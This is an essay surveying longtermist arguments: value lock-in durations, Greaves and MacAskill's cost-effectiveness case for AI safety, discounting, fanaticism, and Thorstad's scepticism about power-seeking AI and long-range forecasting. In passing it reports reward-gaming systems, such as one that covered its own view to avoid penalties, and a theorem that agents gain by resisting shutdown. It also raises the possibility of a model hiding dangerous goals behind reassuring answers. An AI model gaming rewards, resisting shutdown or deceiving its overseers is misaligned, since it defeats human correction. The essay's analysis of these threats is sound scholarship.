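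Space creates a similar problem, because distant colonies couldn't consult one another. Finnveden and colleagues answer that each colony could carry an exact copy of the original values and rules for settling disagreements if colonies met again. They accept alien civilisations as an exception, since aliens might be stronger than the institution.

They call the arguments about storage and outside threats solid but are less sure about alignment and drift. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, since the institution could allow complete stagnation. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

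### The expected duration of a lock-in

Let *k* be the yearly hazard rate of a lock-in, and suppose that it never changes. As in the constant-risk model of extinction, the expected number of full years is then

(1 − k) ÷ k.

If *k* is one in a million, the answer is 999,999 years. In this case, though, only a set of values ends, and civilisation may continue without it.

If a set of values has the same chance *k* of being lost each year, it has an even chance of lasting *n* years when (1 − *k*)^*n* equals one half, so *k* must be about 0.693 ÷ *n*. For a billion years, *k* must be about 7 × 10^-10, or one in 1.4 billion.

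| Chance of ending each year | Expected duration | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 years | 69 years | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 years | 6,900 years | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 693,000 years | 37% | effectively zero |
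| 1 in 1.4 billion | 1.4 billion years | about 1 billion years | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 trillion years | 693 billion years | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

A lock-in that lasts a million years could have little influence on a much longer future. Suppose a free civilisation has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of entering a lock-in, and each lock-in has a 1 in a million chance each year of ending. Free periods would last 10,000 years on average and lock-ins a million, so the civilisation would spend 99% of its time locked in. But over a billion years it would go through about a thousand lock-ins. Values fixed this century would govern only the first, unless they also shaped the later ones.

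Many things could contribute to *k*, including a flaw that every copy shares, a new weapon, a failed computer upgrade, a natural disaster, or a decision by the institution that its work is done. If mass extinctions continue to come every 30 to 100 million years, an institution on Earth would face between 10 and 33 of them in a billion years. For an even chance of surviving them all, it would need a 93% to 98% chance of surviving each one, even if nothing else could harm it.

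The hazard rate would probably also change over time. It might be high while the institution still had rivals, fall once it had spread to several planets, and rise again if it met aliens.

Nobody can measure such a low rate in advance. By the same rule of thumb as before, confidence that *k* is below one in a million would require three million years of operation without a failure, either by one institution or by many added together. If the world had contained 200 states for all 5,000 years of written history, they would have provided only one million years of operation, and their governments fell often. Engineers could run millions of simulated institutions for a few years each. That would reveal common faults, but it couldn't show how an institution would respond to a technology invented in the year 400,000.

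So any estimate depends on judgement, and expected durations can be misleading. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that *k* is one in a thousand and a 10% chance that it is one in a billion. The expected duration is about 100 million years, yet under the more likely value the lock-in would typically end within centuries.

### MacAskill on persistent path-dependence

William MacAskill builds on this work in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), arguing that preventing extinction is not the only way to affect the far future predictably. He defines persistent path-dependence as effects that could easily have gone another way, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good we should expect the future to be.

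He first questions whether extinction matters unusually much for the far future. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also thinks there is roughly an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody here does. If those replacements were as good as we are, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75% less than it first seems. An AI takeover would probably also leave a growing civilisation. Anyone who thinks preventing one would improve the far future must therefore believe that some civilisations are predictably better than others.

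MacAskill lists several ways present values could last. Rulers could live forever, or run copies of themselves. He imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with his own copies. People could design AI citizens who sincerely support the regime, so it would need no secret police. People could also alter their own minds to make a belief unshakeable.

One of his mechanisms doesn't need a dominant institution. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely, and rival powers could coexist without displacing one another. This would answer the objection about competition, but only if defence stays stronger through every later invention. Castles and trenches once gave defenders the advantage, but attackers eventually overcame both.

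He also argues that rulers could achieve permanence in stages, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that was secure for ten years could use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Reaching a million years this way takes 17 stages. If each stage had a 90% chance of success, the government would have about a 1 in 6 chance of completing them all. At 50%, the chance would be 1 in 131,000. The idea therefore works only if each stage is very likely to succeed, and permanent rule would require the risk to keep shrinking from one stage to the next.

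MacAskill cites past purges to show that people will try to lock in their values. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. This is good evidence that rulers want to entrench their beliefs. But Elizabeth quickly reversed Mary's policy, so the argument that AI could make values permanent depends on AI removing the causes of such reversals.

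MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future were equally likely to be excellent or worthless, an event that removed a third of the variance would move the chance of an excellent future from 50% to either 79% or 21%. That would be a very large effect for one century, though much would remain undecided. The estimate is MacAskill's personal judgement and isn't derived from a model.

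### Lock-in as a danger and as protection

The methods that could make a tyranny permanent could also protect a democracy. Finnveden and colleagues count the permanent adoption of bad values as a possible existential catastrophe. They also think some stability may be necessary to prevent one, since a society in which anything can change may eventually become a permanent tyranny. Their examples of goals an institution could preserve include democratic decision-making and a ban on weapons of mass destruction.

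One proposal is an institution that resists all change except through processes its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill describes a version in which two countries could agree on a treaty and build all their military and police AI systems to obey it, provided that each could inspect the other's systems. Neither would then have to trust the other's future leaders, and the treaty could prevent a war without lasting forever.

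Stable AI systems have a drawback even when their goals seem good, because their makers may have chosen badly. Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift may also resist correction. Lock-in could also happen without anyone planning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses mathematical models of societies in which people often consult AI, and finds a risk of value lock-in when the AI's values don't adapt as social norms change. MacAskill adds that moral progress may depend partly on new generations who don't inherit all their parents' views, and that people who could design their successors might remove this source of progress.

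The protective measures may also harm the systems that carry them out. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that repeatedly resetting and testing human minds would be seriously unethical, and that doing this to digital minds might be too.

MacAskill compares a stored constitutional AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution. He thinks the founders may already have steered the far future, if their liberal ideas end up in AI-enforced institutions. But the text they signed in 1787 guaranteed jury trials for crimes and also required people who escaped slavery to be returned to their owners. An AI that had faithfully enforced that text ever since, with no procedure for amendment, would still be enforcing both provisions.

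## Greaves and MacAskill's case for putting the far future first

Even if AI can make some of today's choices last for millions of years, people still have to decide how much those choices matter compared with the needs of people alive now. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the far future should come first in the most important decisions. They compare spending on AI safety with buying mosquito nets. Even using the lowest of their three estimates of the future population, they calculate that AI safety saves 4,000 times as many lives for the same money.

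### What is best and what people ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill defend a claim about value, which they call axiological, and a claim about duty, which they call deontic. The axiological claim is that in the most important decisions today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the next hundred years or so. They judge options by the results people can expect when they decide, so a sensible safety project was still a good choice even if it fails.

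Greaves and MacAskill need only one option with very large far-future benefits to establish this claim. Suppose that no option achieves more than 1 unit of good this century, and that one option achieves 100 units later without harming anyone now. An option within 10% of the best must then achieve at least 90 units in total. At most 1 of those can come this century, so at least 89 come later.

The claim covers only a few kinds of decision, and it doesn't imply that mosquito nets are a bad purchase. Greaves and MacAskill apply it to societies and donors who can spend money on any cause, and to people choosing a career. They think it is far from obvious that the claim also holds for decisions about having a child. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney also think the standard arguments support only a minimal form of longtermism, and leave open whether a more expansive form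 is plausible.

The deontic claim is that people ought to choose an option close to the best for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people must choose something close to the best when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral rule forbids it. In wartime, for example, people may have to give up luxuries and time with their families that they could otherwise keep. Greaves and MacAskill don't think the argument justifies atrocities, and they say France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

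Some philosophers deny that tiny benefits to enormous numbers of people can add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. His enlistment would barely change anyone else's prospects, yet it may be clear that he has a duty to enlist. They concede in a footnote that he isn't giving up a chance to save many identified people, whereas a donor who turns away from a malaria programme might be. This difference leaves a real gap in the argument for the duty, but it doesn't affect the claim about value.

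A revised version of the 2021 working paper appeared in 2025 as a peer-reviewed chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, which Greaves and colleagues edited. It still defends both claims and still compares humanity to an imprudent teenager. The collection also includes chapters by critics, some of whom reject the paper's assumption that future people matter as much as present ones.

### The calculation for AI safety

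Greaves and MacAskill begin with six scenarios for the future population, which they take from the researcher Toby Newberry.

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
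| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The largest scenarios dominate any average across scenarios. A 0.01% chance that biological people fill the Milky Way contributes 10^32 expected lives by itself. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate, which a 0.1% chance of the Solar System scenario without digital minds would be enough to reach. Their low estimate is 10^18.

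Greaves and MacAskill don't want their argument to depend on speculative scenarios alone, so they add a restricted estimate of 10^14 future people, which assumes no chance of digital minds or space settlement. Barrett and Schmidt point out that this is still about 10,000 future people for each person alive. In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Thornley gets 10^14 from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years with ten billion lives per century.

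The next input is the risk of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence, which Greaves and MacAskill assume is only 0.1% over the coming century. In surveys, experts tend to put it at 1% to 10%. Greaves and MacAskill also assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of these catastrophes, which lowers the total risk by 0.1% × 1%, or 1 in 100,000. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion.

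The benefit of spending $100 is one in a trillion times the expected number of future lives, which comes to a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low one and 100 on the restricted one. Greaves and MacAskill compare this with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures. The 1% figure has the weakest support, since nobody has observed a prevented AI catastrophe. The table varies this figure and keeps the other inputs fixed.

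| Share of AI catastrophes that $1 billion prevents | Lives per $100, main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

On the restricted estimate, bednets do more good than safety spending if that spending prevents fewer than 1 in 400,000 catastrophes, and the threshold falls to 1 in four quadrillion on the main estimate. The table assumes that safety spending helps more than it harms. Whether anyone can foresee such effects is a separate dispute.

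Greaves and MacAskill also try a very pessimistic combination, with 10^14 future lives, a 0.001% risk and spending that removes only 0.001% of that risk. AI safety spending then saves 0.001 lives per $100, and bednets save 25 times as many for the same money. They call this combination unreasonable but accept that others will disagree.

Their restricted estimate is less cautious than it looks, because it assumes that humanity will survive for a million years on average. If the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, as in David Thorstad's examples, surviving this century gives humanity only five centuries on average, counting this one. At ten billion lives per century, that makes 50 billion lives, and $100 of AI safety work saves 0.05 of them, only twice as many as $100 spent on bednets. Expecting many other dangers to continue can therefore remove nearly all of AI safety's advantage,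 even if every assumption about AI stays the same.

The result also applies only to the next dollar spent. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill described AI safety as extremely neglected, and wrote that the only large foundation focused on it spent under $30 million a year. The field now has much more money. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the Future of Life Institute alone has received over $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. Another billion dollars would probably achieve less than the first billion. Greaves and MacAskill weren't sure their conclusion would hold in a world that already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects, but no country spends close to that share.

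### Discounting for time and for extinction

Some critics think that moral reasons alone refute longtermism, whatever the facts about the future. *How to neglect the long term* (Wilkinson, 2023) describes this strategy. One such reason is that future benefits should be discounted. At 1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for 1 ÷ 1.01^1,000, or about one 21,000th, of the same benefit today. If the population stayed constant, the entire future would be worth 100 years of the present. At Newberry's rate for Earth, that is ten billion lives, so $100 of AI safety work would be worth 0.01 lives, less than half as much as $100 of bednets. On these figures, any rate above about 0.4% a year makes bednets the better purchase.

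Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument. Like most moral philosophers, they reject such a preference, because pain and death don't seem to matter less when they happen later. A king in 1026 who discounted at 1% a year would have let 20,000 people die in 2026 to save one of his subjects. Greaves and colleagues write in their chapter on long-term thinking that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. Economists are more divided. In a survey of academic economists who work on discounting, 38% agreed that the rate of pure time preference should be zero.

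Economists have another reason to discount money. Future people will probably be richer, so an extra $100 will do less for them than for people today. That reason doesn't apply to a year of severe pain, which hurts rich people too.

Philosophers who reject pure time preference can still discount future benefits for the chance that nobody will be there to receive them. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% a year, humanity would have about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 years, so a benefit in the year 3026 would count for about as little as it does under pure time preference. But unlike a rate of pure time preference, the risk of extinction is a forecast that evidence can correct, and safety work can change the risk itself. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% a year would raise the chance of surviving for 1,000 years to 37%. Greaves and MacAskill already allow for extinction when they estimate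 the expected number of future lives, so a separate discount for it would count the same risk twice.

There may be other grounds for caring less about distant people. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener argues that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He thinks discounting for time is either unjustified or too weak to stop the argument for putting the far future first. His own reason resembles a parent's for caring more about her own child than about a stranger's, and it could well permit somebody to spend her life fighting malaria. But a future life would have to count for less than one 4,000th of a present one to reverse the restricted estimate, and Riedener thinks we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do.

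### Fanaticism about tiny probabilities

Reasoning with expected value can favour a tiny chance of an enormous benefit over a certain but smaller one. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Critics call a theory fanatical if it requires such gambles however small the chance of success. Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

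Greaves and MacAskill reply that the chances in their own case aren't so small. They estimate that a billion dollars has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, and note that people sensibly wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of death. This reply is incomplete, because preventing a catastrophe produces an enormous benefit only if a long future follows. If the restricted estimate depends on a 0.1% chance of humanity lasting a billion years, the chance of preventing a catastrophe and also getting that future is 1 in 100 million. For a $10,000 donation, it is 1 in ten trillion.

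A better reply is that avoiding fanaticism has very implausible consequences. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a series of gambles that starts with a certain benefit. Suppose each step lowers the chance of winning by 1% of its current value and makes the prize ten times larger. Each step looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of winning is one in a trillion. Someone with consistent preferences who prefers the certain benefit to the final gamble must refuse at least one step. At that step, she must think that a slightly lower chance of winning outweighs a prize ten times as large. She would have to make the same kind of judgment even if each step made the prize a billion times larger.

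In *Exceeding expectations*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a rule that keeps most of the sensible advice of expected value without its extreme results. His rule forbids an option only if another stochastically dominates it, meaning that the other gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value and a better chance of reaching some level. Taken in isolation, neither saving a thousand lives for certain nor taking a long shot at saving a quintillion dominates the other. The certain option has a better chance of saving at least one life, while the long shot has a better chance of saving a quintillion, so the rule permits both.

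That can change when the chooser takes into account her uncertainty about everything she doesn't affect, such as how many creatures live elsewhere in the universe. The certain option raises total value to a given level only if the rest of the universe falls short of that level by at most a thousand lives. The long shot does so if it succeeds and the shortfall is at most a quintillion lives. If she is uncertain enough about the rest of the universe, the long shot is more likely to make up the shortfall whatever the level, so it dominates and the rule requires it.

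How much uncertainty is needed depends on its probability distribution. In a double exponential distribution, larger errors become less likely at a steady rate. With this distribution and a prize far larger than the average error, the long shot dominates only if the average error is at least the certain benefit divided by the long shot's chance of success. If the choice is between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of the prize, the average error must be at least a quadrillion lives. With less uncertainty, a chooser may take either option.

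AI safety passes this test much more easily. A billion dollars of bednets saves 250,000 lives, and the same money has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, so an average error of 25 billion lives is enough. If the effects of donations are proportional to their size, the threshold is the same for a donor with $10,000, because the certain benefit and the chance of preventing a catastrophe shrink by the same factor. Greaves and MacAskill had worried that individual donors might be more open to the charge of fanaticism than societies are, but under Tarsney's rule this proportionality makes them equally open to it.

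However, the rule has the odd consequence that whether a donor may buy bednets could depend on how unsure she is about life in distant galaxies. Greaves and MacAskill criticise some rivals to expected value for this kind of dependence on things a choice cannot affect. Anyone who finds this dependence unacceptable must either accept fanaticism or reject one of Beckstead and Thomas's steps.

### What a person-affecting view leaves

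The calculation counts every life that extinction would prevent as a loss. On a person-affecting view, those lives don't count, so nearly all of the benefit of preventing extinction disappears, leaving only the benefit to the eight billion people already alive. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, AI safety would then cost $12,500 per life saved, about three times as much as bednets. With a 5% risk, the median in one survey of AI researchers, the cost would fall to $250. The forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimates $375 per life for AI safety and $4,500 for global health. AI safety could therefore be a good use of money even for someone who counts only people alive now, but for reasons that don't involve the far future.

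Greaves and MacAskill describe an AI system that takes over and settles the stars, and a dictator who hands his rule to an AI successor. Large populations might exist in these futures as well as in better ones, so AI safety work would mainly affect how well those populations live. Such work might be worthwhile even if future lives will be bad on average, because making a lasting civilisation less miserable would still do good, although preventing extinction would then do harm.

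Whether this benefit counts on a person-affecting view depends on how the view treats people whose existence depends on our choices. A narrow view compares how the same individuals fare in both futures. Because policies change who is born, the two populations soon have nobody in common, so on a narrow view nobody is worse off under the dictator. A wide view allows us to match people in one future with different people in the other and compare how well they live. Greaves and MacAskill reject narrow views as implausible. They make a related point about climate change, which is that governments clearly ought to prevent the damage even though most of it is expected to fall on people not yet born, and climate policy also changes who those people will be.

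The AI's future must also contain someone whose life could go better. If machines without experiences replaced humanity, a takeover would be like extinction, and a person-affecting view would dismiss most of the loss. Suppose that only a tenth of AI catastrophes would leave a large population that matters morally, and that preventing such a catastrophe would improve each of those lives by as much as a good life is worth. The restricted estimate would then fall from 100 lives per $100 to 10, which is still 400 times better than bednets. Like Bostrom's estimate, this one depends heavily on whether digital minds have experiences.

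A person-affecting view can also accept a more general form of longtermism. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, defines general longtermism as the demand that moral rankings count even very distant consequences. Advice to reduce "futuristic" threats follows only with further moral and factual commitments, including the view that creating good lives is valuable, which many people reject.

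### Doubts about the risk from AI

Thorstad's June 2026 paper disputes one of the factual commitments. A common argument for AI risk starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give a system reason to seek the same means. More money, computers and control would help an AI system whether its goal was to cure cancer or to make paperclips. Thorstad doesn't deny that power is useful, but he argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that many systems would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

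Thorstad thinks the usual examples of AI systems with bad goals don't support the stronger claim. One system that lost reward for each unwatered tomato it could see put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys and then collected keys while ignoring the chests. These systems were very simple, and he thinks language models understand their instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model understood that doing so would be wrong, but a chatbot's answer is weak evidence about what an AI agent would do with real tools and a difficult task. A system with dangerous goals might also give a reassuring answer, as Thorstad acknowledges.

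Thorstad also examines a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They show that if the values an agent gives to different outcomes are shuffled, the agent does better by staying switched on under most arrangements, because shutdown leads to only one outcome and continued operation leads to many. Thorstad replies that counting possible goals doesn't show which ones training will produce. He could commit many crimes against an old woman crossing the street, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one. His reply is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. It doesn't show that training will produce safe goals, but he claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger.

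Thorstad then argues that doubts about AI risk weaken the wider case for longtermism, because many longtermists call AI the leading existential risk of this century. Those doubts also make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. How far Greaves and MacAskill's own figures support him depends on the size of the future. On their restricted estimate, $100 saves 0.02 lives if spent on pandemic preparedness and 0.00003 if spent on finding the remaining large asteroids, compared with 0.025 if spent on bednets. Only AI safety beats bednets on that estimate, and it would still do so until the assumed AI risk fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in four million. But if humanity also faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, halving the assumed AI risk would bring AI safety level with bednets.

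On the low estimate of the future's size, pandemic preparedness saves 200 lives per $100, so someone who accepts that estimate could dismiss the danger from AI entirely and remain a strong longtermist. This does not hold for someone with a person-affecting view, because pandemics and asteroids threaten the far future mainly by preventing people from existing.

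## David Thorstad on why long-run effects seldom decide

Thorstad also has an objection that would apply even if the danger from AI were real. In *The scope of longtermism* (2025), he argues that effects on the far future should rarely determine what people do. Most effects fade, he says, and nobody can foresee whether those that last will be good or bad. People also seldom know which of their options would help the far future most.

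### A case Thorstad accepts

Thorstad targets a narrower claim than strong longtermism. He asks when far-future effects "swamp" all others. For this to happen, the best option's expected long-term benefit must be close to the highest available, perhaps at least 90% of it, and must exceed the expected short-term effect of every option. He sets aside policies that are good in both the short and long term, because longtermism changes nothing if it recommends what people would have chosen anyway.

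He accepts for the sake of argument that one public programme met both conditions. Since the 1990s, the Space Guard Survey, funded by the US Congress, has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. Asteroids of that size hit the Earth about once every 600,000 years. Thorstad supposes that an undetected one would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, uses a low estimate of 10^13 future lives, and calculates that the survey cost about $7 per life saved.

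His inputs give a much higher cost. The chance of extinction this century would be 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in six billion. Even if the survey removed that risk entirely, it would save about 1,700 lives in expectation, at roughly $42,000 each, ten times the cost of saving a life with bednets. The $7 figure seems to leave out how rarely such asteroids strike. With 10^18 future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate, the cost would be 42 cents per life, so Thorstad's example works only if the future is large enough.

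Thorstad thinks the asteroid survey avoids all his objections because the effects of extinction don't fade over time, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and Congress knew the survey was something it could fund. An earlier version of the paper claims only that such options are rare, and exempts donors who are free to support any cause.

### Effects that fade

Large, lasting benefits are usually less likely than small ones, and their expected value depends on how fast the probability drops as the benefits grow. Suppose a grant has a 1 in 10 chance of saving ten lives in the far future, which is worth one life in expectation. If each tenfold larger benefit is 20 times less likely, a hundred lives add 0.5 to the expected value, a thousand add 0.25, and the total for all possible benefits is two lives. If each tenfold larger benefit is only five times less likely, every step adds twice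 as much as the one before. The chance of saving 10^15 lives is then worth about 16,000 lives by itself.

Thorstad believes that most options resemble the first case, which he calls rapid diminution. His AI example is the $30 million or more that effective altruists put into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. According to Thorstad, longtermists increasingly doubted that OpenAI was a strong advocate for safety, and in late 2023 they lost their seats on its board. The AI industry is so large and well funded that even rich donors may struggle to change its course. Lock-in would stop the effects from fading, but a donor's influence would have to last until the lock-in happened.

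Economists have tested how long effects last by comparing places with different histories. Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland compared Vietnamese districts that the United States had bombed heavily with districts it had bombed lightly. They found no lasting harm to population density, consumption or poverty rates as of 2002. Donald Davis and David Weinstein found a similar recovery in Japan, where Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

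Comparisons between districts can miss the effects longtermists care about most. If the war made all of Vietnam poorer, every district shared the loss and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. Thorstad grants that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had other long-term effects, since it ended a major war.

Some studies do find effects that lasted for centuries. From 1573 to 1812, Spanish rulers forced over 200 communities in what are now Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. The economist Melissa Dell compared places just inside and just outside the old boundary of this system. Household consumption was about 25% lower inside the boundary, and stunted growth in children was about six percentage points more common. Nathan Nunn found that African countries that had lost more people to the slave trades, relative to their size, had lower incomes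 in 2000. In his main estimates, a slave trade smaller by one standard deviation went with an income about 50% higher.

The economist Morgan Kelly argued in 2019 that many of these findings could be statistical accidents. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so 50 countries don't provide 50 independent pieces of evidence. If they fall into five regions whose members share a climate, a religion and a colonial past, the true number may be closer to five. Standard tests that count all 50 as independent make a chance pattern look like far stronger evidence than it is. In 27 studies from leading journals, Kelly replaced the historical variable with random numbers that were similar for nearby places. In most of the studies, the random numbers often fitted the modern outcome better than the real historical data did.

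Kelly's test weakens the evidence for lasting effects, but it doesn't show that the effects are zero. Thorstad also observes that the events with lasting effects in these studies usually had enormous immediate effects too, which is more useful to know when making decisions. The slave trades killed and enslaved millions of people, and that harm was reason enough to end them without a theory of the far future.

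### Effects that could be good or bad

Rome's destruction of Carthage in 146 BC had large consequences for European history, but Thorstad doubts that anyone can say, even now, whether they were good or bad overall. A Roman who foresaw their size would still have had no reason to expect a net benefit or a net loss. Thorstad calls this washing out, because the possible benefits and harms largely cancel in the expected value calculation.

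Thorstad's example from AI policy is the American limits on selling advanced chips to China, which some longtermists lobbied for. The limits might slow the development of dangerous AI systems. They may also have worsened relations between the world's two strongest countries, which could make it harder for them to agree on safety rules. If the two effects were equally likely and equally important, the limits would have no expected long-term value.

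Full cancellation would be a coincidence, so Thorstad also uses a model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson in which poor forecasts count for less. Before seeing any evidence, a person expects the long-term value of an action to be zero, give or take a standard deviation of *u*. A forecast equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of *e*. Her best estimate is then the forecast multiplied by

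D = 1 ÷ (1 + e² ÷ u²).

Someone using a forecast should halve it if forecast errors are as widely spread as the true values, and divide it by about 10,000 if the errors are 100 times as widely spread.

This would put AI safety work behind bednets on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, in which $100 of that work saves 100 lives. Dividing by 10,000 leaves 0.01 lives, fewer than the 0.025 that $100 of bednets saves. The two would be equal if the errors were about 63 times as widely spread as the true values. But on their main estimate, $100 of AI safety work saves a trillion lives, and dividing by 10,000 still leaves 100 million. To reverse that result, Thorstad would need to show that larger forecasts also have much larger errors. That is plausible for a forecast built on guesses about digital minds and distant galaxies, but it doesn't follow from the model.

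### Forecasts over 25 years

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes most arguments about long-range forecasting as anecdotal, with optimists listing predictions that came true and pessimists listing famous failures. A proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce a result.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked some suitable questions in 1988 and 1997, and the last answers could be checked in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would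 secede.

Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast of something that happens scores 0.01, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. As a benchmark, they calculated the score of someone who knew in advance how often such events would occur and used that frequency as the probability for every case.

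| Question | Years ahead | Share that happened | Benchmark score | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

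Nuclear specialists' forecasts were still good 25 years ahead. On average they gave a 72% chance to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Border specialists did no better than other forecasters, and errors in border forecasts grew with time two and a half times as fast as errors in nuclear weapons forecasts. People can therefore forecast 25 years ahead with some accuracy on some questions.

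But Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about things that rarely change, to give forecasters a chance. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers during the period. When the researchers extended their curves beyond the data, they found that border forecasters would do no better than always answering 50% after a little over 50 years, while nuclear specialists would still do better than that after 100. A million years is 40,000 times as long as 25 years, and accuracy that far ahead can't be estimated from a curve through three points.

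Longtermists need to know whether a policy reduces the risk of catastrophe in the coming decades and whether humanity's survival would be good, but they don't need a detailed forecast of the year 1,000,000. Even the near-term risk is hard to estimate. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave an average 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, while non-specialists gave 13%. The specialists scored better because no war came. Had one broken out by 2007, they would have scored 0.85 against the non-specialists' 0.73, where lower is better. A good record on ordinary events may therefore be weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes.

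Forecasters also disagree about AI. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-range questions, to debate threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much.

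Even accurate forecasts of single events may not reveal whether the far future will be better. Thorstad points out that it is fairly easy to predict how many malaria deaths a bednet programme will directly prevent, but the programme's overall value also depends on later population, economic growth, government services and much else.

### Options nobody has thought of

A person seeking the best long-term result can choose only among options that occur to her. Thorstad imagines someone fleeing attackers down a dead-end alley. She could stop them by breaking open a steam pipe, but she doesn't think of it. Many decision theorists would say that she has not acted wrongly, because breaking the pipe was never really one of her options.

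His more realistic example is a donor with $5,000 to spend on preventing childhood blindness. There may be 17 children somewhere whose treatment on particular days would greatly improve the course of history, but the donor has no hope of finding them. If she is choosing among half a dozen charities, the short-term benefits to the children they treat will probably determine which is best.

The same could be true of a government choosing among an AI testing institute, research grants and a licensing law. The best option for people 10,000 years from now might be a clause in a technical standard that no official has thought of. If none of the three policies has a foreseeable effect that lasts that long, officials should compare how the policies would affect people in the coming decades and choose on that basis.

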